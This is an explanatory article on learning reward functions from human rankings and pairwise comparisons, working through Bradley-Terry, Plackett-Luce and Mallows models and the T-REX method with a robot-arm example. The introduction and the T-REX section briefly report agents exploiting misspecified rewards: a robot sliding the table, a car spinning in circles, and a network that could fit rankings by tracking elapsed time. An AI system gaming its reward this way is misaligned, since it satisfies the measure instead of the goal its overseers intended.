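# Learning reward functions from human rankings of trajectories: full rankings and pairwise comparisons

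## Learning a reward function from judgements of behaviour

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses what people do or say to infer the goal they want a machine to pursue. It is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) mention a simulated robot that was meant to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. Someone who could not have written a better rule would still have seen from recordings that something had gone wrong, and could have told a better attempt from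 a worse one.

Learning from rankings and comparisons relies on that ability. A person looks at several recorded behaviours and says which are better. An algorithm then infers a reward function that accounts for the answers, and the agent trains on it. The person might put ten recordings in order or compare them two at a time, and researchers differ in which they ask for.

### A robot arm and its reward

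One of the tasks that Palan and colleagues used will do as an example throughout. A robot arm has to bring its gripper to a goal, keeping low over the table and clear of a box that stands nearby. At each moment the arm is in some state (the positions of its joints and of the things around it) and takes an action (a motor command), which leads to the next state. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states, usually with the actions, that records one stretch of behaviour. A reward function $r$ gives a number to each state, or to each state and action together. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards along it:

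$$J(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t).$$

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Work on human judgements mostly leaves out the discount factor that textbooks often use to shrink later rewards. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) report that all the methods they covered that add up rewards do so without discounting, since a person comparing two recordings should not have to allow for later rewards counting less.

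Palan and colleagues described the arm's behaviour by three features: the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the box. The table gives invented values for these features, in arbitrary units, for four recordings of equal length. The last column shows the weighted sum of the features if the person's preferences correspond to weights of −2 on distance to the goal, −1 on height and +2 on distance to the box.

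| Trajectory | What the arm does | Distance to goal | Height | Distance to box | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes round the box to the goal, keeping low | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | Lifts high over the box to the goal | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | Stays low and far from the box, stops short of the goal | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| D | Pushes straight through the box | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

(Applying the weights to averages instead of sums divides every return by the same length, so the order does not change.) The person could not state these weights and never sees the last column. The learner has to find or approximate the weights.

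### What demonstrations leave open

The older way to find a reward function is to have the person do the task. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the original form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which finds a reward function that the observed, optimal behaviour optimises. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward function. The term IRL now also covers inferring a reward function from judgements.

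Ng and Russell identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every trajectory a return of zero and so makes the demonstration optimal. Any constant reward has the same effect if all trajectories are equally long. As a heuristic remedy, they proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This rules out the zero reward, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the demonstrator did the task well.

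Demonstrators often do the task badly. Suppose that a user steering the arm from a keyboard is nervous about the box and produces trajectory C. A reward for only distance from the box (weights 0, 0, 1) gives the four trajectories returns of 3, 4, 5 and 0. C has the highest return, so this reward explains the demonstration perfectly. A policy trained on it will keep away from the box but will get no reward for approaching the goal.

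Much the same thing happened in Palan and colleagues' user study, in which 15 people gave a physical robot five demonstrations each. Many struggled with the controls. In several cases IRL put too much weight on avoiding collisions, and in a test layout with the box closer to the robot, the arm did not even try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have helped, so the failure was not due to IRL alone.

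Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that IRL ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's, because it typically looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations. However, some IRL methods treat the demonstrator as noisily optimal, and the reward that best explains many noisy attempts can give a higher return to a trajectory that is better than any of them. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proved in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that the learner will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by more than a certain margin. This margin grows with the error in the learned reward and with the distance between the trained policy's behaviour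 and the best policy's. A learner with an accurate enough reward can therefore surpass the demonstrator in principle, but it is hard to learn such a reward from demonstrations alone.

### What a judgement rules out

Suppose the person now watches A and C and says that A is better. Any acceptable reward function must then satisfy $J(A) > J(C)$. The zero reward fails because it gives both trajectories a return of zero. Brown and colleagues point out that a single pair of trajectories with unequal ranks is enough to eliminate the zero reward. The reward for distance from the box also fails, since it gives A a return of 3 and C a return of 5.

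When the reward is a weighted sum of features the effect has a simple geometry. Write $w$ for the list of weights and $\Phi(\tau)$ for the features of a trajectory, so that $J(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$. The judgement then requires

$$w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)) > 0,$$

which with the numbers above comes to $-3w_{\text{goal}} - 2w_{\text{box}} > 0$. This inequality cuts the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and discards one side. Each further judgement makes another cut. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that the volume of surviving weights shrinks exponentially in the number of randomly placed cuts, and by their formula seven are enough to remove 99% of it. Real questions do not deliver random cuts, as they acknowledge. If the recordings all resemble one another, the planes may lie nearly on top of each other and the later ones remove very little.

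People also make mistakes, and a hard cut in the wrong place throws away the truth for good. Most methods therefore soften the inequality into a probability, so that the person is likelier to prefer the trajectory with the higher return, and more so the wider the gap. (The usual choices are the Bradley–Terry model for two trajectories and its extension to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model.)

People can also judge behaviour that they can't demonstrate themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) focused on tasks of this kind, and trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

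The person judges whole trajectories, but the reward function scores single steps, so the algorithm has to work out which steps led to the judgement. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Writing the return as a sum of per-step rewards makes the problem tractable, but only if the person's opinion decomposes that way. For example, someone might dislike the arm hesitating twice but not mind it hesitating once. A reward on the current state can't express that preference unless the state records how many times the arm has hesitated.

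A person may also rank a recording higher because it starts with the gripper already near the goal, not because the policy is better. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues generally used clips that began in different states, and they agreed that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret, but they found that their method worked anyway.

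### The answers a person can give

With A, B, C and D on the screen, there are several things to ask for.

| Kind of answer | Example | Possible answers | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison of A and B | A is better | 2 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 choice | A is the best | 4 | 3 |
| Partial ranking: the best two, in order | A, then B, then the rest | 12 | 5 |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 24 | 6 |

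A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two trajectories is better. A best-of-K choice identifies the best of K trajectories and leaves the others unordered, so choosing A from A, B, C and D puts A above the other three but doesn't rank those three against each other. A full ranking orders all K trajectories from best to worst, and therefore orders all K(K−1)/2 pairs. Partial rankings fall between best-of-K choices and full rankings, and leave some pairs unordered. The table shows one example. Another is sorting the four trajectories into a good half and a bad half, which orders four of the six pairs.

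A person may prefer neither trajectory in a pair, either because they find the two about equally good (a tie) or because they cannot weigh one against the other (an incomparable pair). A pair might be incomparable because B reaches the goal at an alarming height while C stays low and never arrives. Christiano and colleagues let their raters report either case. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped incomparable pairs from the data.

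In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) offer an "About Equal" button, but only for questions with two trajectories, because with more than two the user would have to say which ones they were unsure about. Ties carry information, but they cannot replace strict judgements, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any number of ties.

### Two forms of reward function

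The form of the reward function also limits what can be learned from the answers. One common form is a weighted sum of features the designer chooses in advance, so only the weights are unknown. The arm example has this form, with three weights. Palan and colleagues use it, as do Bıyık and colleagues. Doubling all the weights leaves every ordering unchanged, so Palan and colleagues restrict the weight vector to length one or less.

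The other form is a neural network that maps a state to a reward without hand-designed features. Brown and colleagues train their network on states alone, so their method doesn't need a record of the demonstrator's actions. Christiano and colleagues use observations and actions as input in the robotics tasks, and the last few video frames in Atari games.

Wirth and colleagues point out that fixing the features in advance shifts the problem to the user, who needs expert knowledge to define them. If the person cares about the arm's speed and speed is not among the features, no choice of weights will capture it. A non-linear function avoids this but may need more judgements. The studies are roughly consistent with this, though their tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Each person trained Palan and colleagues' arm with one demonstration and 15 questions, while Christiano and colleagues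 put 700 questions to human raters for each of their simulated robotics tasks. The two forms also overlap, since the features in a weighted sum can be the activations of a deep network.

### Work before 2019

Early work already used rankings and pairs together. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a new policy, the expert ranks it against the earlier ones, the algorithm updates its estimate of the return, and the robot looks for a promising policy to show next. After $t$ policies the expert has given a full ranking, but the algorithm works with the $t(t-1)/2$ pairs that the ranking implies. It fits a linear return estimate that may violate some of these pairs, with a penalty for doing so. Akrour and colleagues aimed to learn a competent policy from a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

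In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) turned ratings of whole dialogues into pairwise preferences and learned a reward from those. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not use the ratings because it treats all its training examples as equally good. Their method beat the competing methods they tested.

Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning. Their raters compared clips one to two seconds long and averaged three to five seconds per question. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as a 2012 successor to Akrour's method, which asked about whole trajectories, and used less than ten times the human time. Pairs of trajectories remain a standard format. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example,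 starts from expert demonstrations and refines the policy with binary comparisons.

In a survey published the same year as the work on clips, Wirth and colleagues note in passing that a ranking contains more information than a binary preference, but that it is unclear whether the expert can convey the extra information reliably. Researchers have since adopted three practices for dealing with this doubt.

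- Brown and colleagues take a ranking of demonstrations and train a neural network on the pairs it implies, in an algorithm called T-REX.
- Palan and colleagues, and later Myers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, fit the whole ranking as a single observation with a probability of its own.
- Bıyık and colleagues ask small questions, each chosen to be informative for the learner and easy for the person.

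The citations "Brown et al. 2019" and "Bıyık et al. 2019" could each refer to more than one paper. Brown's T-REX paper trains on the pairs of a given ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum's better-than-demonstrator paper, also from 2019, introduces D-REX, which needs no human rankings because it generates its own by adding noise to an imitation of the demonstrator. Bıyık's *Asking Easy Questions* is the paper that asks small questions. It defines them for any number K of trajectories but sets K to 2 in all its experiments. Bıyık's other 2019 papers include one on choosing questions in batches and, as a co-author, one on rewards that change over time.

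## The probability of a ranking, and the case of two trajectories

For two trajectories, the usual rule for turning returns into probabilities of answers is the Bradley–Terry model. Writing $A \succ B$ for "the person prefers A to B", it gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{J(A)}}{e^{J(A)} + e^{J(B)}} = \sigma\big(J(A) - J(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ increases from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so if two trajectories have equal returns, each has probability one half of being ranked above the other.

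Recordings A, B and C of the robot arm had returns of 1, 0 and −1. Adding one to each gives 2, 1 and 0, which are easier to work with and give the same probabilities. The person prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Under the model, this person therefore puts A and B in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

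The odds are $e^1 = 2.72$ to one that A beats B, the same that B beats C, and $2.72 \times 2.72 = 7.39$ to one that A beats C. In this model, odds always multiply along a chain. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), I. J. Good derived the whole model from that requirement in 1955. Ernst Zermelo had already used the formula to rate chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry had rediscovered it in 1952.

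In a chess tournament each player has a separate strength, but in reward learning a trajectory's strength is its return, which comes from a reward function that all trajectories share. A fitted model can therefore predict judgements about trajectories that nobody has compared. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) make the same point about reward models for language models, which score written responses instead of trajectories.

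### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to any number of trajectories. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of all K trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return.

With returns of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and they add up to 11.11. The person picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. That leaves B and C, and the person picks B with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The correct order therefore has probability

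$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486.$$

For a ranking $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K$ the general formula is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{J(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{J(\tau_j)}}.$$

The product stops at K−1 because the last trajectory has no competitors left.

Hamm and Belkin (2015), in *Probabilistic Zero-shot Classification with Semantic Rankings*, relay a way to picture the process. A vase holds an endless supply of balls marked A, B or C, here in the proportions 7.39 to 2.72 to 1. Someone draws balls one at a time and writes down each letter the first time it appears.

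The defining assumption is Luce's choice axiom: the relative chance of picking one item over another does not depend on what else is on offer. When all three recordings are available, the person picks A first with probability 0.665 and B first with probability 0.245, a ratio of 2.72. With C out of the way the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the ratio is still 2.72. (People can violate the axiom, for instance when two of the options are near-duplicates.)

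### Two trajectories, and the best of K

When K = 2 the product has only one factor:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{J(\tau_1)}}{e^{J(\tau_1)} + e^{J(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(J(\tau_1) - J(\tau_2))}} = \sigma\big(J(\tau_1) - J(\tau_2)\big).$$

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{J(\tau_1)}$, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting Plackett–Luce to rankings therefore makes the same assumption about people as fitting Bradley–Terry to separate comparisons. The two methods differ only in how many trajectories people see at a time.

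The first factor is the probability that A is chosen as the best of the K trajectories. The rankings that start with A all share this factor, and the products of their remaining factors sum to one because these rankings cover every order of the other trajectories. In the example, the order A, B, C has probability 0.486 and the order A, C, B has probability 0.179, which add up to the first factor, 0.665. Economists use this formula, the multinomial logit, to model which product a shopper buys or which route a commuter takes. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, describe standard discrete choice models as Plackett–Luce restricted to top choices.

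The same model gives the probability of a partial ranking. If the person names the best two of four in order, the probability is the product of the first two factors. If they sort the four into a good half and a bad half, the probability is the sum of two such products, one for each order of the good half. A learner can therefore combine all these kinds of answer in one likelihood, where every term depends on the same reward function.

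### Noisy returns, sorted

There is another way to arrive at the same model. Suppose that the person perceives each trajectory's return with some error, so that its apparent value is

$$U_i = J(\tau_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

and then simply sorts the trajectories by apparent value. If the errors are independent and come from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$, the resulting rankings follow Plackett–Luce exactly. Fang and colleagues credit this result to Yellott (1977).

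The derivation is short. For A to come top, A must have some apparent value $u$ and all the others must fall below it. Multiplying the Gumbel density for A by the probabilities for the others, and adding up over all values of $u$, gives

$$P(A \text{ top}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{J(A) - u} \exp\Big(-e^{-u} \sum_j e^{J(\tau_j)}\Big)\, du = \frac{e^{J(A)}}{\sum_j e^{J(\tau_j)}}.$$

That is the first Plackett–Luce factor. The later factors follow because the integrand depends on which trajectory won only through the multiplier $e^{J(A)}$, so the winning value is independent of the winner's identity. By the same reasoning, learning that B and C both fell below some value doesn't change the probability that B is higher than C. Second place therefore goes to B or C with the same probabilities as if they were the only two trajectories.

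There is a psychological and a practical argument for assuming Gumbel errors. Hamilton and colleagues describe the psychological one, by Thompson and Singh (1967), in which a sensation results from many small stimuli. The errors are typically Gumbel if the strongest stimulus determines the sensation, and they are normal if the average does. For pairs, normal errors lead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose fits are usually very similar to those of the model with Gumbel errors. The practical argument is probably more important. Zhao and Xia note that among models that sort noisy values, Plackett–Luce is the only one known to have a closed formula for the probability of a ranking. Normal errors require an integral over all K apparent values.

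In the sorting account, whether A ranks above B depends only on the apparent values of A and B. Adding C to the ranking therefore doesn't change the probability that A precedes B, which remains 0.731. The repeated-choice formula gives the same total when we add the probabilities of the three orders in which A precedes B, which are 0.486 for ABC, 0.179 for ACB and 0.066 for CAB. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) states the general property, internal consistency, which holds for any subset of the ranked items.

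### Three pairs do not make a ranking

Since every pair in a ranking follows Bradley–Terry, it is tempting to multiply the three pairwise probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(A \succ C) = 0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.881 = 0.471.$$

This is less than the 0.486 that Plackett–Luce gives. Both numbers are correct, but for different experiments.

The product is the right answer if the person faces three separate questions and makes fresh errors on each. The Bradley–Terry model treats comparisons as independent given the strengths, so, as *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) explains, its likelihood is a product over all the comparisons. Three separate answers can form eight patterns. Six of them correspond to rankings. The other two are cycles, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of all three. Each cycle has probability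 0.064, so about 0.127 of the total probability falls on answers that no ranking can produce. (The two cycles are always equally likely under Bradley–Terry, which is another way of stating Good's rule about odds.)

In a ranking, by contrast, each trajectory has a single error that all its comparisons share. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Including a further factor of 0.881 for that pair lowers the product even though the outcome was already certain. The products for the six possible rankings add up to 0.873 rather than 1, so they are not a probability distribution.

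Rank-breaking uses this product anyway, because it fits a ranking's pairs as if they were separate answers, as T-REX does. Han and Xu call the resulting likelihood misspecified, but it gives each pair the right probability. They proved that under suitable conditions the fitted strengths still converge to the true ones, with some loss of precision.

Dividing by 0.873 makes the six products add up to one and raises the probability of the correct order to 0.539. The result is a valid distribution, but it describes a different kind of person, who compares the pairs separately and starts over whenever the answers contain a cycle. In 1950, the statistician Babington Smith proposed the general family of such models, in which each pair has its own probability (Joe and Verducci, 1993, *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings*). Here those probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula.

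Restarting changes the probability of each pairwise ordering. The person now ranks A above B with probability 0.765 rather than 0.731, so pairs within the ranking no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula used for the individual comparisons. Fitting this model to a set of rankings would generally give different returns from fitting Plackett–Luce, and would take more computation. Hamm and Belkin point out that the normalising constant of the Babington Smith model has no known closed form. Computing it directly for ten recordings means adding up 3,628,800 products, whereas the Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking is a single product of nine factors.

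### Mallows models

The main alternative to Plackett–Luce is the Mallows family, which does without returns altogether. A Mallows model has a central ranking $\pi_0$ and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(\pi, \pi_0)}.$$

The usual distance $d$ is Kendall's, which counts the pairs that the two rankings order differently. $\lambda$ controls how tightly the rankings cluster around the centre. With Kendall's distance, the model is a special case of the Babington Smith model in which the person orders every pair correctly with the same probability, however far apart the two items are. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* describes the same process of generating pairs and restarting if they form a cycle, and proposes a variant that keeps the cycles.

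The table gives the probability of each order of A, B and C. The Mallows column uses ABC as the centre and $\lambda = 1$. Rounding affects some totals.

| Order | Plackett–Luce | Product of three pairs | Product, renormalised | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0.539 | 0.486 |
| ACB | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| BAC | 0.216 | 0.173 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| BCA | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
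| CAB | 0.066 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| CBA | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| Total | 1 | 0.873 | 1 | 1 |

Mallows and Plackett–Luce give four of the six orders the same probabilities, but only because the returns are evenly spaced and $\lambda$ matches the spacing. They differ on BAC and BCA. Under Plackett–Luce, the person is more likely to swap the top two recordings (0.216) than the bottom two (0.179), although the gap in return is the same. This is because the person chooses from the top down. If the person instead rejected the worst recording first, with the corresponding probabilities, the two figures would be reversed.

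If A and B were almost equally good, Plackett–Luce would make BAC nearly as likely as ABC, but the Mallows probabilities would stay the same. This insensitivity is a serious drawback for reward learning. A reward function could determine the central ranking of a Mallows model by sorting the trajectories by return, but that ranking changes only when two returns cross. Most small adjustments to the reward therefore have no effect on the likelihood, so gradient-based training has no direction to follow. Finding the best central ranking for a collection of rankings is also NP-hard in general, as Hamm and Belkin note, though heuristics exist. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* mentions both families as common choices and adopts Plackett–Luce as the natural extension of the best-of-K model that roboticists already use.

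### What neither format reveals

Add a constant $c$ to every return. Each exponential in the Plackett–Luce formula is then multiplied by $e^c$, on the top and on the bottom, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{J(\tau_i) + c}}{\sum_j e^{J(\tau_j) + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{J(\tau_i)}}{e^c \sum_j e^{J(\tau_j)}} = \frac{e^{J(\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{J(\tau_j)}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every return leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged, for any K. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same answers as the arm's original returns of 1, 0 and −1, or as 102, 101 and 100. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states this invariance explicitly for full rankings. A person's ranking of ten dreadful recordings therefore looks just like a ranking of ten excellent ones. Listwise models, which fit a whole ranking at once, cannot learn an absolute reward scale from such data, although writers sometimes say they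 do.

Statisticians settle the matter by convention. Han and Xu require the strengths to add up to zero, while Zhao and Xia set one of them to zero. In reward learning, the form of the reward function may settle it. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of three features with no constant term, so the learner has no weight that would shift every return equally. The designer chose that form, however, and it was not inferred from the rankings.

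Adding the same constant to every trajectory's return leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step has the same effect only if all the trajectories are equally long, because it adds $c$ times a trajectory's length to its return. If the lengths differ, the probabilities change, and a positive $c$ favors longer trajectories.

Fixing a zero point requires an item of known value. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons by strength of preference. The score of a comparison is the winner's utility minus the loser's. *ResponseRank* adds an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom of each ranking, which pushes the model to predict positive differences. This gives the differences a zero point but not the utilities, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged.

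### How noisy the person is

Both formats can reveal the size of the differences in return, relative to the person's noise. If someone prefers A to B in 73.1% of many repeated questions, the estimated difference in return is $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$. Whether that difference is large depends on how carefully the person judges. Many versions of the model account for this with a parameter $\beta$, the inverse temperature, and replace $J$ by $\beta J$ in every formula. In the sorting account, a larger $\beta$ means smaller errors.

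| $\beta$ | Prefers A to B | Ranks A, B, C correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

At $\beta = 0$ the person answers at random, so each of the six rankings has probability one sixth. As $\beta$ grows, the model approaches the hard cuts described earlier, in which the person never makes a mistake.

We cannot estimate $\beta$ and the size of the reward separately from the person's answers, because only their product appears in the formulas. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 with $\beta = 2$ give the same probabilities as returns of 4, 2 and 0 with $\beta = 1$. The learner therefore has to fix one of the two. It can set $\beta$ to 1, in which case the size of the returns reflects how consistent the person is. Or it can limit the size of the weights, as Palan and colleagues do, in which case a separate $\beta$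 determines how consistent the person can appear.

If a person's answers are too consistent, the maximum likelihood estimate may not be finite. For example, if the only data is that the person preferred A to B, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference in return grows. The same happens if every ranking puts A first, B second and C third. When each item has its own strength, Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite estimates: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once. This requires the person to be inconsistent sometimes. Otherwise, a prior or a limit on the weights has to keep the estimate finite.

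Even when the estimates exist, a small change in a near-certain probability can change them a lot. Suppose that A and C each beat B with probability 0.99. The model then gives A and C equal chances of beating each other. If the probability that A beats B rises to 0.999, the odds of A over B go from 99 to 999. Because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, the probability that A beats C rises from 0.5 to 0.91. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Xu and Kankanhalli found this sensitivity in both models and proved that Plackett–Luce with longer rankings is strictly less sensitive than Bradley–Terry.

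## Ranking demonstrations and training on the pairs

The simplest way to use a ranking is to train on the pairs it implies, as Brown and colleagues do in T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). The demonstrations can all be poor, and once someone has ranked them, training needs no further human help. The hope is that a reward function that explains why one poor demonstration ranked above another will also give higher returns to trajectories better than any of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues call this extrapolation.

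### From ranked recordings to a reward

The network takes a state and outputs a number. To score a trajectory, T-REX runs every state through the network and adds up the outputs, which gives a predicted return $\hat J_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For each pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the two predicted returns into a probability for the correct answer. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

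$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier, so learning the reward requires no simulator and no new runs of the robot. Suppose someone ranks the arm recordings A, B, C from best to worst, and the network currently predicts returns of 2, 1 and 0. The three pairs contribute 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127, for a total loss of 0.753. If the network predicted 0, 1 and 2 instead, the loss would be 4.753.

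If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct ranking of a pair, a training step raises the reward of every state in the better trajectory and lowers the reward of every state in the worse one, in proportion to $1 - p$. For states that occur equally often in both, the two changes roughly cancel. Over many pairs, the reward therefore rises for whatever is more common in the higher-ranked trajectories, whether or not it is the reason for their rank.

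### Training on fragments

Brown and colleagues used twelve demonstrations for each Atari game. These give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes raw video frames as input, so T-REX trains on pairs of shorter fragments cut from the demonstrations. It used 6,000 pairs for most of the Atari games, with fragments of 50 to 100 observations, and 5,000 pairs of 50-step fragments for the simulated robots. Each fragment has the rank of the trajectory it came from.

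Some of the resulting labels are wrong. Recording A of the robot arm ranks above recording C because the arm reaches the goal in A and stops short of it in C. But a fragment from the start of A, when the gripper is still far from the goal, may look worse than one from the end of C.

Training can still find the right reward if the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better of two players scores a point in 60% of fragments and the worse player in 40%. If we draw one fragment from each, the chance that only the better player's contains a point is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that only the worse player's does is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The remaining pairs have a point in both fragments or in neither, so they don't affect the value of a point. Of the pairs with a point in only one fragment, 31% have the wrong label. The loss is lowest when the predicted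 probability that the fragment with the point wins is 0.69, which makes a point worth $\log(0.36/0.16) = 0.81$.

The wrong labels made the reward for scoring smaller but didn't change its sign, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. Over a game of 100 fragments, the better player would score about 20 more points and get a return about 16 higher, so the predicted order of whole games is practically certain.

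This averaging fails if the errors are systematic. In many games, late fragments look better than early ones regardless of who is playing. For Atari, T-REX therefore requires the fragment from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing fragments at random. They think it helps because it excludes comparisons between a late part of a bad demonstration and an early part of a good one, and because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

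The rule also creates a shortcut. Because the two fragments are equally long, a reward equal to the time since the start of the game would fit every pair except those whose fragments start together. A network that could infer this time from the screen could fit the training data without learning anything else about the game. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score, the number of lives and several other indicators, which removes the most obvious signs of elapsed time. Other signs remain, such as the number of bricks left in Breakout, which also measures real progress.

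In the racing game Enduro, policies trained on short fragments scored no points, so Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games and kept only every third to sixth frame.

### Training the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains a policy to achieve a high learned return. For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged their rescaled outputs. They also added the simulator's usual penalty for effort, after checking that the penalty alone does not make the robots move forward. For Atari, they used one network and passed its output through a logistic function, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Every step therefore adds a positive reward, so longer games tend to have higher learned returns.

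### Results on simulated robots

The robot tests used three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which have to run forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrator was a PPO agent being trained on the true reward. Brown and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals, recorded one run from each version and kept only the worst runs. For HalfCheetah, stage 1 consists of the worst 9 runs and stage 3 of the worst 24. The table gives the distance travelled.

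| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by time | Better of two imitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
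| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. The most striking result was in Hopper at stage 1, where none of the nine demonstrations got further than about 3.7 but the trained policy reached 15.1, close to the 15.9 that PPO achieves with the true reward. The HalfCheetah videos show an example of extrapolation, in which the trained policy crawls like the early demonstrations but moves faster.

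The policy clearly failed on Ant at stage 2, covering 7.3 compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration and 182 for PPO with the true reward. The learned returns correlated less well with the true returns for Ant than for the other two robots.

For the column headed "ranked by time", Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with the order in which PPO had produced the recordings, assuming that later ones were better. T-REX again beat the best demonstration in seven of eight settings, and it beat both imitation methods in six. Ranking by time requires no judgements, but it requires a learner that improves. Here PPO improved because it was training on the true reward, which would not be available in a real application.

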